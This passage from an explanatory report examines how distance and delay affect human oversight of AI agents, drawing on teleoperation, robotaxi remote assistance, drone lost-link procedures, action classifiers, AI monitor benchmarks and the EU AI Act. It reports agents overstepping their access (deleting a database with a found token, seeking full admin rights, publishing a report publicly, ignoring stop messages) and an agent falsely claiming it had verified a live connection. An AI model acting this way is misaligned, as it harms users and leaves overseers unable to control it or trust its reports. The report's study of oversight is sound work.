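People may well catch more in later review than in routine approval. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who judged finished answers caught about half of the wrong ones. But half of the answers were wrong, and judging them was the participants' whole job, so the figure is not comparable with the testers' 13.6%. None of these experiments made a fair comparison, which would show the same rare dangers to similar people, some of them live and others hours later.

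Anthropic distinguishes routine approval from careful review. In its March post, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 13.6% figure comes from people answering one prompt after another in the middle of other work, so it doesn't measure how many of the ten commands they would catch if they had only those ten to read.

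## How far do findings about remote machines apply to AI agents?

Without a fair experiment on delay, much of the case that distance weakens the oversight of AI agents rests on a comparison with remote machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. Separation from a machine makes its operator worse at detecting problems and slower to respond.
2. People who oversee AI agents are separated from them in the same relevant ways.
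3. Overseers of AI agents are therefore also worse at detecting problems and slower to respond.

Findings about remote machines apply to AI agents only if whatever harms the remote operator's work is also present for the agent's overseer. "Separation" covers several possible causes, including delay, missing cues and lack of background, and some apply to overseeing agents better than others.

### How much does separation harm remote operators?

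The evidence is strongest for the effects of delay. In experiments beginning with Ferrell's robot arm, people did the same tasks more slowly when the picture was delayed. The evidence on detection is weaker because much of it comes from records of accidents that cheap components and missing backup systems also helped cause.

Delay may also matter less than it used to. Varga and Haidegger argue in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that 5G mobile networks can now meet the needs of most remotely operated machines under favourable conditions. They think the main limits on performance today are the operator's skill, situation awareness and mental workload, and the interface's design.

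| Use | Acceptable delay | Main bottleneck today |
|---|---|---|
| Remote surgery | Ideally under 200 milliseconds, at most 300 | Surgeon's skill, stable touch feedback |
| Remote driving | Under 100 milliseconds for data from the car, under 20 for commands | Driver's situation awareness, occasional long delays |
| Care robots | Under 500 milliseconds | Interface, training, cost |
| Precise industrial work | Under 50 milliseconds | Operator's skill, division of control |

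They put the delay on 5G at 10 to 50 milliseconds and judge it good enough for all four uses. That is convincing for video, but delays at the slower end of the range would exceed the limit for a remote driver's commands and the 10 milliseconds they allow for a surgeon's touch feedback.

To support the claim about people, Varga and Haidegger cite studies in which better displays improved performance on the same network, and others in which extra cameras gave operators more information than they could take in. They also ran a small test in which five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a wire without touching it. The round-trip delay was under 20 milliseconds, but performance still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback generally helped the experienced participants but gave novices more to think about.

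Nobody in the test worked with a longer delay, so the test can't show whether the operator matters more than the network. It does show that operators can still have a lot of difficulty when the link is nearly perfect. The same is true for people overseeing AI agents, where the link adds almost nothing to the delay.

### What an agent's overseer has that a remote pilot lacks

The delay in overseeing an AI agent depends mostly on how people choose to spend their time, whereas a remote pilot cannot shorten a satellite delay by paying more attention. The engineer who slept through an overnight run, for example, could have shortened a seven-hour delay by setting an alarm. Delays of this kind are easier to reduce than satellite delays, but also easier to ignore.

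The research on delay therefore applies only partly to AI agents. The waits at each correction add up for an agent's overseer much as they did for Ferrell's operators. But delay makes a robot arm swing back and forth because the operator steers it continuously, and nobody steers an agent that way.

Researchers can ask what a pilot on board a remotely flown aircraft would have noticed, because the aircraft has a cockpit or could have had one. An agent has no cockpit, and nobody could have smelled or felt PocketOS's database disappearing. Researchers could instead compare remote oversight with watching the agent live, or with doing the whole task by hand. Someone doing the task by hand is more like a pilot on board, because they know the reason for every step, but they give up the benefit of having an agent.

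Driverless cars fall in between because they still have a driver's seat. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin, Texas, climbed into a Waymo car that was in the way and drove it into a parking garage. He got in after about 30 seconds, then took nearly another minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automated driving and move the car. Someone who takes over from a coding agent may first need much longer to work out what it has built.

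The lack of a cockpit also gives an AI agent's overseer an advantage over a remote pilot. The overseer can often read exactly the text that the model received, whereas a ground station cannot reproduce everything a pilot on board would sense.

Software is also easier to stop and examine than an aircraft. An agent can usually wait while its overseers think, which an aircraft in flight can't do. A developer can copy the agent's files, restore an earlier state and show the same record to several reviewers. Reviewers of the Kabul strike could replay the video but couldn't undo the strike, whereas reviewers of an agent's run can sometimes replay it and reverse its effects. However, restoring the agent's files doesn't reverse effects outside its workspace, such as an email it has sent.

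People who supervise automation can fall out of the loop, losing track of what it is doing, even when they are close to it. This can happen to a pilot sitting in the cockpit while an autopilot flies, and it can also happen to someone overseeing an AI agent, so moving the overseer closer to the machine would not help.

### Why an agent may be harder to oversee than an aircraft

An aircraft that moves faster than its pilot can react may still do no harm, because the sky around it is usually empty. But an AI agent can complete hundreds of harmful actions before its overseer has read about one, as the file deletions reported in September illustrate.

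An agent also chooses its own methods. A remotely piloted aircraft has only a few ways to reach a waypoint, whereas PocketOS's agent found an access token by itself and the September agent wrote its own script. Pilots learn the normal sound of an engine because it stays much the same from flight to flight. An overseer has less chance to learn what a normal run looks like if the agent may solve the same problem differently the next time.

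The most important difference is that an agent writes its own summary and final report, and people judge its work partly by them. A faulty altimeter may show an aircraft 300 feet too high or too low, regardless of which reading the pilot would prefer. But if an agent's training rewarded reports that people approved, its mistakes will tend to make the work look better than it is, even without any intention to deceive. The false claims of complete reviews that Smyth and colleagues found are errors in this direction.

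Pilots can also check one instrument against another that works independently. An agent's summary, stated reasoning and the tests it writes all come from the same model, so they may repeat the same misunderstanding. The log of commands and tool results is more like an independent instrument, because ordinary software writes it. The log can be incomplete, but it is not biased toward making a failed task look successful.

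### How a driverless car asks for help

Remote assistance for driverless cars has features of both operating a remote machine and overseeing an AI agent. The car is physical and moves through traffic, but software drives it and a distant person responds to its requests for guidance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters in which several companies explain their systems.

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which Waymo's software assigns to an available worker with the right training. The worker looks at the situation, enters an answer and returns to the pool to wait for a request from another car. The exchange takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before the worker answers.

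Most of the delay comes from the remote worker rather than the network. Waymo reports a median one-way network latency of 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. If an exchange with a US worker takes five seconds, the network round trip accounts for 6% of that time.

Remote driving is much more sensitive to the quality of the link. Tesla allows its workers to drive a car directly as a last resort, but at no more than 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that some research suggests can make remote driving dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that neither research nor federal standards have established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

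Lack of context may be the greater problem. Waymo's workers do not follow a car before it requests help, so they depend on what the tool displays and on how the car's question is framed. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the tool displays what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's planned actions.

The question a person is asked affects what they look for. A worker who has to say whether a road is closed will look for barriers and signs, and may not look for a cyclist. An approval prompt can narrow an overseer's attention in the same way. If PocketOS's agent had asked for permission to delete a test volume, the question would have contained the mistake, and a person who considered only whether the test volume was still needed would have said yes.

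### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

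The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's account gives the question and the answer but not the images the worker saw or how long the worker took to answer, so readers cannot tell whether the worker had a poor view, looked at the wrong thing or answered too quickly. The question's wording may have contributed, because "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. The question also did not mention that the car would start moving if the worker answered no.

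Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the same scene.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the case also casts doubt on the assurance that a car will ignore bad advice. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and refuse to drive into an obstacle, but it is much less able to reject an answer to a question it could not settle itself. Since Waymo's cars resolve most requests before anyone answers, the answers they do use may mostly concern points where they have the least basis for disagreeing.

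The error should not be blamed entirely on distance, however. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, even though their drivers were on the street with a full view. Some of those drivers may have seen the signals and ignored them.

It is unclear from the wider record how often remote workers contribute to such cases. By 24 November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses and had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Waymo by email whether it would comply and whether it had fixed its software (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo said it had finished updating the cars that month.

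In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The case on East Oltorf Street shows that a wrong answer can make a car drive on after it had correctly stopped, but one case can't show how often this happens.

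### What a remote driver needs to know

Research on remote driving has focused on helping the operator better understand the scene. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on remotely operated driverless cars, lists delay, a narrow field of view, awkward camera angles, unfamiliar surroundings and poor depth perception among the operator's difficulties.

Graf began by asking operators what information they needed, then designed and tested several aids. One helps the operator recognise what in the scene triggered the car's request for a person to take over. Another uses the operator's head position and gaze to predict which camera view they need. A third, the Predictive Corridor, shows where the car will be and the area it would keep travelling through if the network failed.

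Only the corridor deals directly with delay. The other two help an operator who hasn't seen what came before, and an overseer returning to an agent after an hour is in the same position. For that overseer, the equivalent of the camera view might be the file that led the agent to ask its question. The comparison is limited because a driver can often recognise an obstacle at a glance, while an analysis that uses the wrong fruit fly looks normal.

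### Testing the effect of distance directly

Neither Anthropic's approval experiment nor the review studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how long after a run people reviewed it or how much background they had.

A robot experiment comes closer to the design such a test would need. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck or failed to go on. Participants could intervene once per tunnel, by marking a point for the robot to head towards. Jiang and colleagues had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened.

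Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced people, who tended to wait until closer to the point of failure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants knew the robot might free itself. Inexperience can therefore lead to unnecessary interruptions as well as missed problems. But a stuck robot is easy to see, so the result is weak evidence about silent errors, where novices may do nothing.

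The most experienced group had only five people. The statistical test appears to have treated each person's four runs as if they came from different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The study also varied expertise rather than delay.

The same method would suit AI agents well, because their runs are easy to record. Researchers could plant faults in a set of runs and divide reviewers into four groups. Two groups would watch the runs at their original speed with a stop button, and two would receive the complete record the next morning. One group of each pair would also get background on the task, such as the fact that Python and MATLAB number lists differently. For every fault, the researchers would note whether the reviewer caught it, how soon, and whether the harm was still reversible.

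If the informed reviewers caught as many faults the next morning as they did live, the delay would have left them less time to act without making them worse at detecting faults. They might even catch more the next morning, since they could reread a confusing step. If the uninformed reviewers did badly both live and the next morning, lack of context would be a larger problem than delay.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose live reviewers caught 13.6% of the faults, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and later reviewers caught 9%. With one fault per person, the experiment would need about 740 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several faults in each person's runs would reduce that number, but more frequent faults would probably be easier to catch.

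## Which measures make up for distance?

Developers are already trying to make up for distance without such an experiment. Their measures range from rest breaks for the person reading the log to software that blocks commands. Most mainly address one of the three losses: time, information or understanding.

### Gaining time

A person who needs 30 seconds to respond can't stop a nine-second deletion, so a faster safeguard is needed. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It works whether or not the overseer is awake. Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across about 2,000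 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A third had to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, but it missed some. One reason is that it, too, can lack context. A command that discards unsaved changes is harmless if there are none, and uploading code is routine if the destination is private. Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current state before a command that could discard changes, and has it check where an upload is going. Anthropic has also specified that the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request.

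A second way to gain time is to hold an irreversible action until someone approves it, which Mitchell and colleagues call action gating. This keeps the intervention window open for as long as the overseer needs. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest offering alternatives in the approval prompt, so that the overseer has to choose between options instead of accepting or rejecting one. Gating fails if the software doesn't recognise the action as dangerous, or if the overseer approves it out of habit.

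Staged execution puts the delay after the agent's work instead. The agent changes a copy, and the software applies the changes to the live system only when someone accepts them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend presenting a complete unit of work in one batch, so that the overseer can judge related changes together. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is similar, except that the deletion goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. No published experiment supports either arrangement, but the time budget does, since a person who looks once a day will always look within 48 hours. Both arrangements help less with actions outside the copy, although software can hold an email as a draft.

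### When nobody answers

A held action raises the question of what the agent should do if no answer comes. Designers of remotely piloted aircraft had to settle this early, because an aircraft that loses its radio link cannot stop in mid-air and wait. Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages:

1. *The link drops.* The aircraft keeps following the last command it received, and an onboard timer starts.
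2. *The timer runs out.* The aircraft begins the lost-link procedure that the pilot programmed.
3. *The link returns.* The pilot takes back control and decides whether the original flight plan still makes sense.

The timer exists because many interruptions last only milliseconds, and an aircraft that changed course at each one would be a nuisance. Near an airport the timer may have to run out after a few seconds, while elsewhere the aircraft can safely continue for much longer. Until it runs out, any command might be the last. A pilot may turn briefly towards rising terrain, intending to turn away again, and lose the link before sending the second command. In the third stage, the aircraft may lurch when the link comes back if the pilot moved the controls during the outage.

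The procedure can also go stale as the aircraft moves, which is how the crew described earlier came to have one that would have flown their aircraft into terrain. Another pilot's aircraft kept losing its link, turning for home, regaining the link and going back to its mission, which used up fuel. The pilot therefore set the timer to "just short of the actual mission duration". This stopped the needless turns, but after a real failure the aircraft could have followed its last command for almost the length of the mission. Claude Code users who bypass permission prompts make a similar trade, giving up a safeguard's protection because it interrupts them too often.

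A fallback needs a second channel that doesn't depend on the first. When a remote pilot loses the link to the aircraft, the radio usually cuts out too, because voice calls travel over the same link. One crew that lost contact did not have the air traffic controllers' phone number and spent a few minutes finding it. Summer Yue had a similar problem when an AI agent was deleting her email. She could reach it from her phone only by sending messages, which it ignored.

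An agent could follow the same three stages. After asking a question, it would continue with approved work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replied within a set time, it would save its work, stop, and alert a second person. When the answer arrived, the software would check whether anything relevant had changed before acting on it. Silence would never count as permission, since an overseer who says nothing may be asleep. One condition of the military simulation by Cummings and Mitchell used the opposite rule: the computer fired unless the operator vetoed it.

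Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for an aircraft, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable, so the fallback would have to finish the step or reverse it. The fallback could also become unsafe when circumstances change. "Carry on in the test system" is a safe instruction until the agent finds a token that also gives access to the live system, as PocketOS's agent did. This design comes from aviation, and researchers have yet to test it on agents.

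Claude Code already has one fallback of this kind. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approvals. If this happens overnight, the agent waits until somebody wakes up.

### Showing the present instead of the past

When engineers could not shorten the delay to a remote machine, they tried to predict what the operator would see without the delay. A predictive display uses the operator's latest commands to calculate where the machine should be now, and draws it there on the delayed picture. In 1990, Bejczy, Kim and Venema laid a simulated robot arm over the camera view of a real one. In a simple tapping task, the overlay helped operators significantly when the arm was moving freely and the delay was long.

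In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues tested predictive displays on a real rover with a three-second delay, about what an operator on Earth would face when driving on the Moon. Twelve students steered the rover through an obstacle course that they could see only through its camera. Each drove the course four times, once with delayed video alone, once with each of two predictive displays, and once with live video. One display cropped and stretched the delayed picture to imitate the view from the rover's present position. The other drew a green outline on the unaltered picture where the rover should be by now, and white outlines along its recent path.

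Both displays cut the difference in completion time between delayed and live video by at least half, and the students found the driving less demanding. But neither display measurably improved accuracy over delayed video alone, judged by how close the students kept to the middle of the gaps between obstacles. They were more accurate with live video than in any of the delayed conditions. Everyone drove with live video last, so practice may explain some of its advantage. *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (Richter, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern when three surgeons and seven novices moved rings between pegs with a surgical robot. At a delay of one second, the display made them faster but had no effect on their error rate.

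A predictive display can be wrong because it shows what should be happening. Matheson's displays assumed that the ground was flat and that the rover obeyed every command. If a wheel had caught on a rock, the green outline would have continued along the predicted path. The error would have lasted only about three seconds, because each prediction starts from the newest picture. Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, argues that the need for an accurate model limits such displays to simple tasks in places with a known layout. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes newer systems that learn to generate the future video frames, but these frames are also predictions and can be wrong.

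Rosenberg tested an alternative that needs no model of the remote site. A "virtual fixture" is a simulated surface that the operator can feel through the controls and use like a ruler to guide a movement. The delay doesn't affect the fixture because it is generated on the operator's side. Six people used a remote arm to put pegs into holes. A delay of 450 milliseconds reduced their performance by 44% without fixtures, but caused no measurable loss with the best ones. Limits on an agent's permissions are similar because they restrict its actions without waiting for anyone to see what it is doing.

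For AI agents, the closest thing to a predictive display is a preview that lists what a command would change. It would have helped the developer whose cleanup script reached into a live project, if the preview had followed the same links as the script. But the log of an agent's run is usually up to date within moments, so the overseer mostly needs help finding the important parts.

### Finding the decisions worth checking

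In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench, a set of tests for AI monitors that point out decisions a user should check. Each of its three tests contains 100 examples from software engineering:

- *SpecGAP* removes several requirements from the document describing a task, 484 in all. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document no longer covers. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse the ranking of the models being compared.
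- *SilentSwap* leaves the document alone but makes five changes to the code that contradict it. In one, the program gives credit for answers with a similar meaning when the document requires an exact match. The existing tests still pass, so they give no warning.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses records of real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The record stops just before the objection, and the monitor has to identify the decision that provoked it.

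Sun and colleagues also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a tool to help monitors. It divides the material into small pieces of evidence, each labelled with its source, and groups pieces that belong to the same activity. A group from the record of a run contains the user's request, the agent's actions and its response, while a group from code contains a condition, an operation and a result. Finally, the tool gathers related groups together and draws links between them. It builds the graph using fixed rules, without calling an AI model, so the same material always produces the same graph. An AI monitor then reads the relevant parts and judges which decisions the user should see.

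Sun and colleagues tested eight models with and without the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the averages below weight each model equally.

| Test | What the monitor had to do | Without graph | With graph | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Find the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Explain what had changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7 of 8 |
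| FeedbackTrace | Cite the right evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 7 of 8 |

On SilentSwap, the graph helped the monitors find a change far more than it helped them explain it. It restores lost information but does less to improve understanding. An analysis of three models' failures supports this. On FeedbackTrace, the models failed on 55 to 66 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model and on which of two AI judges marked the answers. In every failure, the monitor had received the complete evidence. On the other two tests, the same was true of at least two-thirds of the failures.

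Long records made the task harder. When FeedbackTrace sessions were split into thirds by length, three of the models, working without the graph, cited the right evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest third, where an overseer returning to an overnight run would need it most.

In the main tests, the monitors were told that there was something to find. In a separate test, half of the examples contained no decision worth raising. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the FeedbackTrace sessions that contained such a decision and 16% of those that did not. At these rates, if five of every 100 ordinary sessions contained one, the monitor would flag about three of the five and about 15 of the other 95, so the overseer would have to read about 18 alerts to find three real problems. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the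 sessions with a decision worth raising but also 84% of those without one, which is little better than flagging everything.

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to OpenAI's Codex agent and had it review its own work on five research tasks. In one, the agent reported that it had verified a connection to an outside service because all four checks had passed. The review showed that the checks had used a stored response and that the agent had made no live request. In all five tasks, the agent disclosed the main problem only when it ran the review. However, each task was run only once with the review and once without, so chance could account for some of the difference. Neither these cases nor the benchmark tested whether people make better decisions with the tool. They might not, since the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built to clarify traces barely improved people's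 accuracy.

### Restoring understanding

Reviewing a plan before execution lets the overseer supply background while it can still shape the work. In another of the Codex tasks, the agent had to choose the best settings for a program that sorts cases into categories, but the plan did not define "best". One setting was right 70% of the time and found every relevant case. The other was right 80% of the time but found only a third of them. Without a review, the agent chose the second and explained its assumption afterwards, whereas with a review it asked before choosing. The user also preferred the second, so the outcome was the same, but in medical screening the user might have preferred the first because it missed no cases.

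Plan review has more support from everyday use than the other measures for understanding, because Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands. It fails when the agent departs from the plan. In a third Codex task, the agent was comparing a new search method with saved results from an old one when a Windows permission error made it switch to a backup way of running the experiment. The backup generated random numbers differently, which made the comparison unfair. Nobody reading the plan could have foreseen this. The agent noticed the problem only when a later review compared what it had done with what it was supposed to do.

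A handover briefing gives the next overseer background that the log lacks. It could cover the agent's permissions and connections, any irreversible steps, and any doubts that the departing overseer never wrote down. The evidence comes from aviation and is mixed. A handover exposed the stale lost-link procedure, but a normal briefing at Nogales did not prevent the pilots' mistake with the fuel lever. People brief each other only on what they think to mention, so a checklist has to cover the rest. Researchers have not tested such briefings on people who oversee agents.

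Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures to keep overseers alert and skilled. Enforced breaks would end long sessions before attention fades. Rotation would move people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it alone. Shifts would divide a long run among several people. At important moments, the software would pause and show the overseer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or require them to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

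The evidence for breaks comes from research into vigilance, such as Mackworth's clock experiment, in which a half-hour rest restored people's accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper and does not test any of these measures on people overseeing agents. Rotation also has a drawback, because every handover requires the new overseer to catch up. If attention lasts half an hour and catching up takes 15 minutes, someone who rotates every half hour spends half of each turn catching up. Rotation therefore suits short, separate decisions better than a long run in which each step depends on earlier ones.

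Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. Planting errors would also make errors more frequent, which tends to make them easier to spot. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming to score well on the measure. Overseers might learn to recognise the planted errors and little else.

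### Should people check routine actions at all?

Anthropic would hand routine checking to software because people did it much worse than software in its experiment. Fewer interruptions also let agents work longer. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, although these users chose the mode themselves and may differ from other users.

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same failures. If people oversee badly because the work is tedious and confusing, developers and employers should change the work. Handing more of it to software leaves people with less practice and less idea of what the agent is doing when they have to handle a difficult case. They argue that better tools won't be enough, because a clear explanation doesn't help someone too tired to read it and may lead people to accept a wrong answer. Passi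 and Singh add that an overseer without the time, authority or expertise to step in may still be held responsible when something goes wrong. They want employers to provide all three, and designers to add deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or redirect the agent.

Both sides support some of the same measures. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automatic checks and limits on an agent's autonomy, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two sides differ on what happens to people's attention once software does the routine checking. Anthropic's approach works best if people use the attention they save on the decisions that matter, but Mitchell and colleagues expect it to drift. An experiment could settle this by giving one group every prompt and another only the dangerous ones, then comparing how many dangerous actions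 each group caught.

On present evidence, software should check routine commands. It does this much better than people clicking through prompts, though nobody has tested it against a rested expert with a well-designed task. Difficult cases remain a problem because they put the overseer in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators. When auto mode returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks, the overseer has to judge an action the software has just blocked, after seeing few of the steps that led to it.

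### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Whether the article covers an agent depends on what the agent is used for, so much everyday coding work is probably outside its scope.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

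- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

These rules do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, most of which were still in development.

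Article 14 does not settle the dispute over routine checks. It does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no time limit for stepping in. A compliant system could include an automatic check, a well-rested reviewer, or both. Meeting the requirement for a safe halt takes more than a stop button, because somebody has to work out in advance which states are safe, as pilots do for a lost link. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since a warning did little to protect students from it in the flying experiment Skitka reported.
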